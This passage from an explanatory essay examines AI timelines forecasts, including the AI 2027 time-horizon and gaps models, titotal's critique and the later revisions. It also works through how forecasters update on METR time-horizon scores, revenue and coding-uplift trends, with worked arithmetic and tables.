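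| Work without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Master one company's own systems | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Do all this faster and more cheaply | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's total is more than twice Jurkovic's, and the largest difference is over feedback. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score at least 25 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the agents depended on making small changes and seeing whether the score rose, which is impossible on a project without automatic scoring.

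Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the gaps were correlated, so if one gap was hard in a simulation, the others tended to be hard too. This widens the forecast, because a long gap is less often offset by a short one. They also halved the growth of computing power from 2029 and slowed the human contribution to research from about 2028, which pushes the latest dates in the forecast even later. They then shortened the total to account for AI help, as in the time-horizon model.

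*Comments on AI 2027*, a critical post, objects that forecasting AI by adding up gaps has a poor record, because people are bad at guessing what a job requires and find more gaps once AI closes the known ones. The reply was that for most earlier tests, it was clearer in advance that passing would be nowhere near enough. The "anything overlooked" row is meant to allow for unknown gaps, but there can't be much evidence for an estimate of them, so Jurkovic's three months and FutureSearch's fifteen are both guesses.

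Lifland did not fully trust either model. His median for the Superhuman Coder was 2030, later than the models' 2027 and 2028, because he thought they might be muddled, badly framed or missing something important. Other ways of forecasting also mostly gave later dates. He added a year to get from coding to AGI, which put his AGI forecast at 2031. By the end of 2025, after corrections to the models, he thought 2030 looked more accurate than their original results.

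### How an old mode became a new median

In January 2026, a few weeks after AI Futures Project released a new model, several newspapers compared the mode of the old forecast with the median of a new one and mistook Lifland's model settings for Kokotajlo's opinion. AI Futures Project found both errors in *The Washington Post*, the *Daily Mirror*, *The Guardian* and *The Independent*. It also complained that *The Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror* and the business magazine *Inc* had implied that the authors were once confident of the 2027 date.

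The newspapers were right that the forecasters had moved their dates later. But no headline mentioned that Lifland's median for AGI had moved from 2031 to January 2035, a larger shift than in Kokotajlo's median.

The team caused some of the confusion. It admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. Its website had also opened on Lifland's settings, with a note saying so, but the team has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's. AI Futures Project said in the comments on a copy of the post that it had written to every publication. One replied and denied that its article had any mistakes.

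Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, repeated the error in October, after it had been corrected, writing that in January Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. Both years are wrong, and they make a delay of about two and a half years look like one of seven.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both models, examining the code as well as the text. The main objection was to the superexponential curve.

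If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, the time needed for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes. On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite at the start of 2029, even without assuming that AI speeds up research. The starting point has little effect on the date. Suppose the best AI of early 2025 had managed only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter than the real one. AI would then have needed 36 more doublings to reach Lifland's ten-year bar, but would have reached it only eight months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would have been more than 13 years.

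In December 2025, AI Futures Project published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the initial doubling time. The reason for expecting doublings to get easier depends on how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker AI should start with much slower doublings. This gives the more sensible result that the nanosecond AI would be about 160 years behind the real one.

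The reply deals with the thought experiment, but the date still depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the last, which nobody has measured. If each is 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite in 45 months. At 8% it takes 56 months, and at 5% it takes 90. The April model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland replaced that figure with a range in May, and his median moved by only a month, although the rest of the distribution could have changed a lot without moving the median much.

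An AI could have an infinite horizon without being able to do everything. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task people can do, however long, has an infinite 80% horizon. METR's researchers had made the same point and concluded that the trend must eventually become faster than exponential if such an AI is ever built. This is a good argument that the trend will change at some point, but it doesn't establish when, and it gives no reason to think the change had begun by 2025.

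The other main argument is that an AI that gets better at planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes gets better at all long tasks at once. Very long tasks mostly test these skills, while very short ones mostly test specialised knowledge. Lifland first estimated intuitively how hard various doublings would be, then worked out the percentage by which each doubling shrinks. He got about 7% when comparing hours with weeks, and about 30% when comparing weeks with years. By these estimates, the published curve bent too early and not sharply enough later on.

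### Which curve fits the past?

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 to see whether it reproduced METR's earlier measurements. The superexponential version missed them badly. The model also implied that AI had once made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all.

Most of this came from a programming mistake. Halfway to the Superhuman Coder, the code set algorithmic progress at 3.06 times its speed without AI, instead of the 1.87 times Lifland intended. Since algorithms account for only half of progress, overall AI progress ran at twice the 2024 pace instead of about 1.4 times. Fixing this mistake alone made the model's median date nine months later.

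With the mistake fixed, the superexponential curve fits the earlier measurements much better, and the exponential curve fits the oldest ones worse. The authors called the good fit mostly luck, because they had never checked it before publication. They agreed with titotal that the measurements are too few and too noisy to support the superexponential curve, but thought them equally poor evidence against it. Their case for the curve rests on the two conceptual arguments. After the critique led them to reconsider these arguments, they decided that the 45% probability they had given the curve was too low.

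They did withdraw another argument for the curve, which was that the trend would look even more superexponential if it allowed for companies releasing their models sooner after training than they used to. titotal pointed out that this adjustment would have the opposite effect, because if the delay before release has been shrinking, public releases make progress look faster than it was.

### Uncertain numbers and uncertain equations

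titotal's most general complaint was that the forecasts understate uncertainty despite their wide ranges. Each run of the simulation drew new numbers but used the same equations. The spread of results therefore shows how uncertain the date would be if the equations were right, and leaves out most of the chance that they are wrong. The choice among three kinds of curve was the main exception.

To show how much the choice of curve can matter, titotal fitted two rising curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one had gone to infinity and the other had reached a horizon of only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which measurements to trust. Depending on the curve, a Superhuman Coder arrived within a year, within ten years or never. titotal did not endorse any of the curves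 or consider them equally likely. The AI 2027 forecasters wrote that they liked this part of the critique, and accepted "to some extent" that their model understated uncertainty. They replied that they allow for errors in the model in their final forecasts.

Two readers, titotal and Peter Johnson, each received $500 for finding mistakes in the models. Lifland revised both models in May 2025, mainly to account for research getting harder as it goes on. This moved his median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to February 2029, and fixing the programming error moved it to November 2029. His median in the gaps model moved 15 months, from December 2028 to March 2030, but the most likely year hardly changed, because 2027 was still about as likely as 2028.

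All these dates lie well inside the original 80% ranges, so the first version was not wildly overconfident about the date. Its near-term probability held up less well. In the time-horizon model, the chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, almost entirely because people had checked the equations and the code. That was a serious change for anyone who had planned around the first figure. Lifland's own forecast had been much more cautious, with a median of 2030, so in this case his vague distrust of the model was more useful than the model's detail.

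titotal found problems with the presentation as well. A much-shared graph of the predicted trend did not come from either model. The team had drawn it as a simplified illustration, and later discovered that it contained a mistake of its own. The curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new AI systems that merely kept up with the graph were ahead of the model. On this basis the authors argued that they had accidentally understated their case. The S-shaped curve for RE-Bench was less important than it looked, too, because the simulation used only the forecasters' own date ranges. The authors agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point, blamed a shortage of time and dropped it from their next model.

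### The rebuild of December 2025

The next model, the AI Futures Model, combined forecasts of when AI would automate coding and what would happen afterwards. It still relies on METR's trend, but now ties it to "effective compute" instead of directly to the calendar. Effective compute is the computing power a company would need to train an equally able AI using the methods of a fixed year. It grows when companies buy more chips or find better methods. The model calculates how fast methods improve from the number of researchers, the computing power available for experiments and the help researchers get from AI.

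With Lifland's median settings, the new model forecast the Superhuman Coder for December 2031. That is between three and five years later than the old time-horizon model, which gave September 2028 on the exponential curve and January 2027 on the superexponential one. AI Futures Project broke down the five-year change.

| What changed in the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the Superhuman Coder arrives | about 2 years later |
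| New estimates, mostly about the time-horizon trend | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as people | about 1 year later |

The first row largely reflects diminishing returns. In the April 2025 model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, methods kept improving twice as fast forever. In reality, each improvement makes the next harder to find, so the benefit of a doubled research effort wears off. The team hadn't noticed that it was assuming otherwise.

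Very little of the five-year revision came from observing AI systems. METR's measurements at 80% success had risen more slowly than Lifland's settings implied, which accounts for about 0.6 years. The team said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had, so anyone who had thought of the modelling changes could have made most of the revision in April 2025. Newspapers were mostly wrong to attribute the revision to slower AI progress than forecast, although Lifland and colleagues did later judge that events were moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

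The rebuild also changed the shape of the forecast. The new model gave only a 9% chance of a Superhuman Coder before the old model's median date. Lifland and Kokotajlo each adjusted the new model's output. Lifland, as before, moved the median for the Automated Coder later, and he also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it would still not exist in 2050. His intuition was that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend and thought that AI might still lack an efficient way of learning on the job. With his settings, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

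The new model was better tested than the old one, but it was still sensitive to the same unmeasured number, the rate at which doublings get easier or harder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable parameters in the AI Futures Model, against 8 in its own. Changing that rate alone could move the AI Futures Model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model put the automation of 99% of AI research in about 2032, the same year as Lifland's median for the Automated Coder. The milestones differ, so the agreement is loose, but it means METR's objection was not mainly about the date.

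### Wrong date or wrong shape?

The people who wrote *AI 2027* all had median forecasts later than 2027, so a critic who says only that superhuman AI will probably not arrive that year agrees with them. To disagree about the date, a critic would have to argue that the medians were too early, or that 2027 did not deserve even a substantial minority of the probability.

FutureSearch, which also forecast for the project, used the same gaps model as Lifland but got a median more than three years later, mostly because it thought the gaps were larger. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch then added about another year for possible government intervention, a war or other crisis, and AI companies stumbling or putting their effort into other products. FutureSearch's final 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050, and Lifland's ran from 2026 to after 2050. The two forecasts were about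 equally uncertain, but FutureSearch's was centred later. Evidence about how quickly AI was closing the listed gaps could bring them together.

titotal's objection was to the shape, and progress on the listed gaps would not answer it. A reader of the authors' reply put a similar objection in terms of probability. This reader, an AI safety researcher, thought it more likely than not that superintelligence would need at least one more breakthrough in the basic technology. Nobody knows how long a breakthrough takes, so including one would make the forecast much wider and take probability away from the next few years.

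The corrected time-horizon model gave a 30% chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027. If there is a 50% chance that this milestone also needs a breakthrough, and no breakthrough would come in time, the 30% falls to roughly 15%. The median also moves much later, because the scenarios that need no breakthrough can contribute at most 50 percentage points. An objection to the shape of this forecast therefore usually implies a later date, which makes it easy to mistake for FutureSearch's kind of disagreement.

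titotal, however, declined to offer a date or a rival model, on the ground that a precise yearly forecast would only make people overconfident. The advice instead was to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors accepted the advice but thought it impossible to follow without at least rough probabilities. Lifland's example was law school, which costs a great deal at the start and pays off over a whole career. A student who enrols without thinking about AI is in effect betting that AGI is far off, and one who avoids every long commitment is betting that it may be close.

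## How do forecasters update on a surprising model release?

Forecasters do change their dates when a strong or disappointing model comes out, although new AI systems contributed little to the December 2025 revision. Most compare the model with a trend in some measured ability. If the model is well above or below the trend, they re-estimate how fast the ability is rising, or how high it must get before the milestone arrives, and then work out a new date.

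For a time horizon with a steady doubling time, the arithmetic is short:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the best AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, and a forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three work-years of 2,000 hours each. The horizon has to grow 6,000-fold, which takes 12.6 doublings, or about 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling. After some impressive models come out, the forecaster decides that doublings take 4 months and that one work-year would be enough, so the estimated wait drops to about 44 months.

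| Doubling time | Three work-years required | One work-year required |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69 months | 60 months |
| 4 months | 50 months | 44 months |

The faster doubling accounts for 16 to 19 of the 25 months saved, depending on which change the forecaster makes first. It has the larger effect because it shortens every remaining doubling, while cutting the requirement to a third removes only about one and a half doublings.

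### GPT-5 and the jump that didn't come

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. The previous bests were 1 hour 50 minutes and 20 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion thread. One reader there pointed out that the AI 2027 graph had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year, nearly ten times GPT-5's, and took this as strong evidence against the superexponential curve. But the graph was a flawed illustration that rose faster than AI 2027's forecasting model, so GPT-5 fell further short of the graph than of the actual forecast.

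Ryan Greenblatt (2025) updated more carefully in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, had started the year thinking that very fast progress was quite plausible, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. On that path, the 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Progress was faster than usual, but Greenblatt saw no very large jump, and thought the speed-up might be a one-off gain from OpenAI's o3 model in April. The scores are consistent with this, since o3's 50% horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes and the rise from o3 to GPT-5 therefore implies a doubling time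 of nearly 200 days.

Greenblatt forecasts the full automation of AI research, and gave probabilities for two dates. Subtracting one from the other gives three periods.

| Full automation of AI research arrives | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

Greenblatt's probability of an early arrival fell by two-fifths, but the median moved much less. The old median was the start of 2033, and the probability of arrival by then fell from 50% to 45%. Greenblatt gave no new median, but if probability accumulates as fast after 2033 as in the four years before, the new median is about eight months later.

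Under Bayes' theorem, the revisions in the table imply that Greenblatt considered the events of 2025 about half as probable if automation comes before 2029 as if it comes between 2029 and 2032. He considered them almost as probable if automation comes later as if it comes in that middle period. The latest dates did not gain more, he explained, because steady progress was evidence against AI having begun to level off soon after GPT-4, as well as against a surge. He thought there was a reasonable case for raising the chance of automation by 2033, but that the absence of a surge outweighed it.

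Greenblatt reached his conclusion about the next few years by adding up the time each step would take. He expected doublings to take about 170 days, which put an 80% horizon of one month about four years away. He guessed that automated research engineering would take another two years or so, and the rest of AI research between three months and a year and a half more. That adds up to 2032 or 2033. Reaching the one-month horizon by the start of 2028 would require doublings to average 96 days. Greenblatt gave that about a 25% chance, and the later steps would still remain. Full automation before 2028 would therefore probably require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend.

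Kokotajlo could accept the same scores and still put more probability on early dates. According to Greenblatt, Kokotajlo saw about a 35% chance that doublings of the horizon would get easier soon enough to average twice the expected speed before the horizon reached one month, while Greenblatt put the chance at 10% or 15%. GPT-5 did little to settle this disagreement because its horizon of 25 minutes is far below one month.

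Greenblatt based the update on eight months of models from several companies, including GPT-5. A commenter wondered whether Greenblatt was reading too much into that one release. OpenAI might have wanted a small, cheap model that matched its competitors, in which case GPT-5 would be little evidence of how capable a model the company could build. This is a fair worry about GPT-5 alone, but a weaker objection to an update based on many models.

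### Early 2026: a steeper line and a lower bar

The next surprises shortened timelines instead. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, accounted for Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo lowered to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

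These are the changes in the one-hour example, where the steeper slope accounted for most of the shift. Lifland's forecast supports the same conclusion, since his median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's without any cut in the requirement. The example can't show how many months each change contributed to the real forecasts, because the AI Futures Model also allows doublings to get easier and AI to speed up research. But the lowered requirement seems unlikely to have been the main cause of Kokotajlo's shift.

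The change to the slope also deserves more trust than the new requirement, because anyone can check the slope against METR's data, while the requirement was one person's judgement after seeing a good model. Opus 4.6 counted twice in Kokotajlo's forecast, through its score and through the impression it made. That is legitimate if the impression reflects something the score doesn't measure, such as how well the model handles messy work. But the two overlap, and a forecaster who treats them as independent evidence will update too much.

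Even the change in slope came partly from METR's revision of its test in January, not just from new models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new horizons mostly fell within the old margins of error. Small shifts in several horizons can still change a trend's slope, and the new trend was steeper. AI Futures Project gave this as one reason for the shorter doubling time, along with the new models and its own further analysis of the older results.

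The forecasters also cited weaker evidence. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after release, and some researchers at AI companies still expected automated AI research sooner than the forecasters did. AI Futures Project gave these predictions a little weight because, if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

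The steeper slope may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revised test, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly because it started as a small part of their computing budgets. Once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budgets do.

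The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Another measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before the current type of model. A forecaster interested only in the Automated Coder can use the faster trend with some confidence. The case for using it is weaker for TED-AI, which has to match experts at almost everything, but the forecasters' medians for TED-AI also moved earlier by about a year and a half.

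### One model above the trend

In the one-hour example, three work-years are required and the doubling time is 5.5 months. Suppose a new model comes out with a horizon of two hours when the trend predicted one hour. The forecaster could explain this in several ways.

| Explanation | Months to go |
|---|---|
| The model is a fluke, and later ones will fall back to the trend | 69 |
| AI has gained a lasting lead of one doubling, but the slope is unchanged | 64 |
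| Doublings now take 4 months | 46 |

A lasting lead moves the forecast 5.5 months earlier a single time, while a steeper slope moves it 1.5 months earlier for every remaining doubling. One score is consistent with all of these explanations, and a forecaster who concludes from it that the slope is steeper makes by far the largest revision, with the least evidence to support it.

Fitting a line to the data gives only limited protection against overreacting to one model when the series is short. Suppose nine models released two months apart sit exactly on the 5.5-month doubling trend, and the tenth has double the predicted horizon. A line fitted to all ten has a doubling time of 4.8 months. With nineteen earlier models instead of nine, the doubling time would be 5.3 months. The newest model, which attracts the most attention, also affects the slope more than a model in the middle of the series.

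The AI 2027 forecasters made a correction of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. By August 2026 they were also extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In Anthropic's staff surveys, that factor had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. They track uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means no speedup. That quantity had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling about every two months.

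But Mythos Preview scored above Anthropic's long-term trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Lifland and colleagues therefore lengthened the doubling time for uplift minus one to about 3.5 months. The correction in effect treats the gain as about a year of normal progress that happened to arrive in seven months. A further eightfold rise would then take ten and a half months instead of six. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time was longer still, at five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

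The correction assumes that later models will return to the old trend. If Mythos Preview was instead the first model on a steeper trend, the uncorrected figure was more accurate. Nobody could tell which was true from Mythos Preview alone, and the next two or three models were bound to provide better evidence than further study of that one model.

Slopes are also more trustworthy than single scores because errors in estimated task times affect them less. METR estimates how long each task takes a person by averaging the times of those who succeeded, then treats the average as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included. An error as large as the typical difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by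 as much as 10%. This makes sense because an error that raises every model's horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up without changing its slope.

Some errors do affect the slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a fix for a statistical mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. The fix lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out another such error. If the people METR recruited for the harder tasks were more skilled, their faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would differ from METR's estimate.

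### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A model's score is also less informative when the model can do nearly every task in the test. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the January forecast was much too conservative.

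The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model came out two and a half months after the previous leader, so the interval was consistent with anything from almost no progress to a doubling every three weeks. METR's suite contained only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the completion times for many of the long tasks were only estimated, because nobody had timed a person doing them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

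The normal update rule gives a rough estimate of how much measurement error should reduce an update. Suppose a forecaster expects new models to vary around the trend with a standard deviation of about half a doubling. The interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard error of roughly 0.9 doublings, so the forecaster should move only a little over a fifth of the way from the trend to the measured value. If the standard error were a third of a doubling, the share would be about 70%. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally but still revised their forecast substantially. According to the summary in daily.dev's *Import AI 448*, Cotra expected horizons of 100 hours by the end of the year.

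Longer tasks would fix the problem, but people have to attempt them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of work and probably cost over a million dollars. If horizons double every four months, making the longest tasks four times as long would keep the test useful for only eight more months.

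On 20 November 2026, METR extended its test with a new suite of far longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

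If a work week means 40 hours, it matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and is well short of the revised figure of 100 hours, with a few weeks of the year left. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks in between. Still, the January forecast may have needed less correction than it seemed to need after Opus 4.6.

The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A task that every model fails, like one that every model passes, can't separate stronger models from weaker ones, even if one nearly succeeds and another is nowhere close. The test-design task will become informative only when a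 model first designs a test that METR wants to use.

Direct measurements are scarce, so some people now infer a model's time horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would imply.

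A constant gap need not delay the forecast if the required horizon allows for it. Lifland's ten-year threshold of April 2025 already allowed for a factor of 20. Kokotajlo's reduced requirement looks harder to defend. If the factor is 33, one year on METR's scale corresponds to about a week and a half of real work at OpenAI, and an AI reliable only on jobs of that length would probably not replace every programmer. A growing gap is a more serious problem, because the slope of METR's trend would also be wrong for real work. Partly for these reasons, forecasters have turned to evidence from inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the November revisions more than any model's test score did.

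### Deciding beforehand what would be surprising

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on its own for days or weeks at a time. Later that year, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6%. Anthropic's wording varied from "will" to "could", and he took it to mean a chance of around 50%. He proposed counting the prediction as wrong if AI was clearly incapable of automating AI research by July 2027.

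Waiting until then would be slow, and a failure would be fairly weak evidence. Failure has a 94% chance under Greenblatt's view and a 50% chance under Anthropic's, so somebody who began undecided between the two would afterwards give Greenblatt's view a probability of only 65%. Success would be much stronger evidence, favouring Anthropic's view by about 8 to 1.

Intermediate predictions can provide more evidence, and sooner, but Anthropic had published almost none. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt thought this had not come true. He also thought it was a poor measure, because AI was probably already writing most of the code Anthropic's staff committed, yet the staff reported a speed-up of only 20–40%.

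So Greenblatt wrote the missing predictions himself. He compressed the AI 2027 timeline to about 60% of its original length, so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

| Date | What should have happened if powerful AI is due in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes one-day tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; tasks of many months |
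| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI fully automates AI research |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look close to the first row, with a speed-up of 1.75 and tasks of nearly a day. He also wrote down how different outcomes would change his forecast. If 2026 went as he expected, he would lower his probability of full automation before 2029, but become more confident that current methods would lead to powerful AI within 15 years. If the June milestones were reached, his median for the full automation of AI research would move to about mid-2029, with a 20% chance before May 2027. Progress clearly slower than he expected would lengthen his timelines.

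Greenblatt also considered progress that was faster than he expected but slower than in the table. In that case he would shorten his timelines, and he thought Anthropic should probably lengthen its own. The same model release would therefore bring the two forecasts closer together. Without written predictions, both forecasters could claim they had expected it all along.

Time horizons seem to have gone roughly that way in 2026. Greenblatt read METR's trend as implying a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of the year, and the November figure was about a work week. He halved METR's horizons to estimate those for engineering tasks inside a company. Halving the November figure gives two or three working days, which is more than he expected but far less than the table requires. The halving was a guess, though. Naam's comparison, which uses a different success rate and a different kind of work,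 suggests dividing by 33, which would make progress in 2026 look slow even to Greenblatt.

The speed-up figures also conflict. The factor of 4 in Anthropic's staff survey would easily pass the June milestone, but in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt put the speed-up at about 1.6, which would miss even the March milestone. People who say how much longer their work would take without AI tend to count tasks they would never have attempted without it. Greenblatt instead asks how much faster a person would have to work without AI to be as well off as with it, which gives a lower figure. He responded to the survey with another advance prediction. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a post in which he promises to shorten his timelines radically if Mythos really did make Anthropic's staff four times as productive.

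## Can evidence make forecasters more confident without moving the date?

Like Greenblatt, AI Futures Project said in advance how it would interpret new evidence. Around New Year 2026, it expected to become at least slightly more confident over the year if its dates moved earlier or stayed about the same. By August this seemed to have happened. Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines were only slightly shorter, and that better evidence and modelling had left them "somewhat more confident".

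The dates had moved more than that summary suggests. In April, AI Futures Project had put Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, about seven months earlier, and Lifland's was January 2030, about half a year earlier. The time left until Kokotajlo's median date had fallen from about 27 months to 15, and only four months of that twelve-month drop came from time passing between the two forecasts.

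A shorter wait can narrow a forecast by itself. If Kokotajlo's uncertainty had stayed proportional to the wait, the gap between his 10th and 90th percentiles would have shrunk by more than 40%. But the forecasters felt more confident because three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder had given similar dates.

### Time horizon, revenue and uplift

In the AI Futures Model, an Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level, but nobody knows what that level is. Until August, the model's estimate of that level was based on METR's time horizons.

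Lifland and colleagues now described two "huge weaknesses" in this method. First, it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Second, people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards, which can change the date by years. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. Even if the trend didn't bend and the horizon kept doubling every four months, AI would reach the top of that range 55 months after the bottom.

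The revenue method uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. According to AI Futures Project, this revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. AI Futures Project extends this relationship to guess how much the leading developer will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. Because the method ties revenue to capability rather than to the calendar, the forecast can change if companies build data centres more slowly or if AI speeds up research.

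Revenue can also rise for reasons that have little to do with capability. A company earns more if it uses more of its chips to serve customers or widens its profit margin on each answer. The authors tried to allow for this in choosing their parameters. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected a slowdown and used a median growth rate of five to seven times a year.

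Suppose an Automated Coder arrives when the leading company earns 20 times as much as it does today. That would take 16 months if revenue grows tenfold a year and 20 months if it grows sixfold. If the requirement is instead 100 times today's revenue, it would take 31 months at sixfold growth. Because revenue grows so quickly, a fivefold error in the guessed requirement moves the date by less than a year, though nobody has a good way to check the guess.

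The third method extrapolates coding uplift. The authors gave it the most weight because they were less uncertain about how much uplift an Automated Coder implies, and because uplift minus one seems to grow more steadily with effective compute than time horizons do. They conceded that time horizons are easier to measure.

### From twice as fast to twenty times as fast

In its simple form, the uplift method needs three numbers: the uplift today, the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and the time that uplift minus one takes to double. The number of doublings still to come is:

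doublings = log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028, the same date the accompanying online calculator gives.

With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the wait is 15 months, ending in November 2027. With a doubling time of 8 months, the wait is 34 months, ending in June 2029. The table also varies the starting point but keeps the requirement at 20.

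| Uplift today | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 3.5 months | If 5 months | If 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | July 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| 2 | 4.2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4 | 2.7 | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

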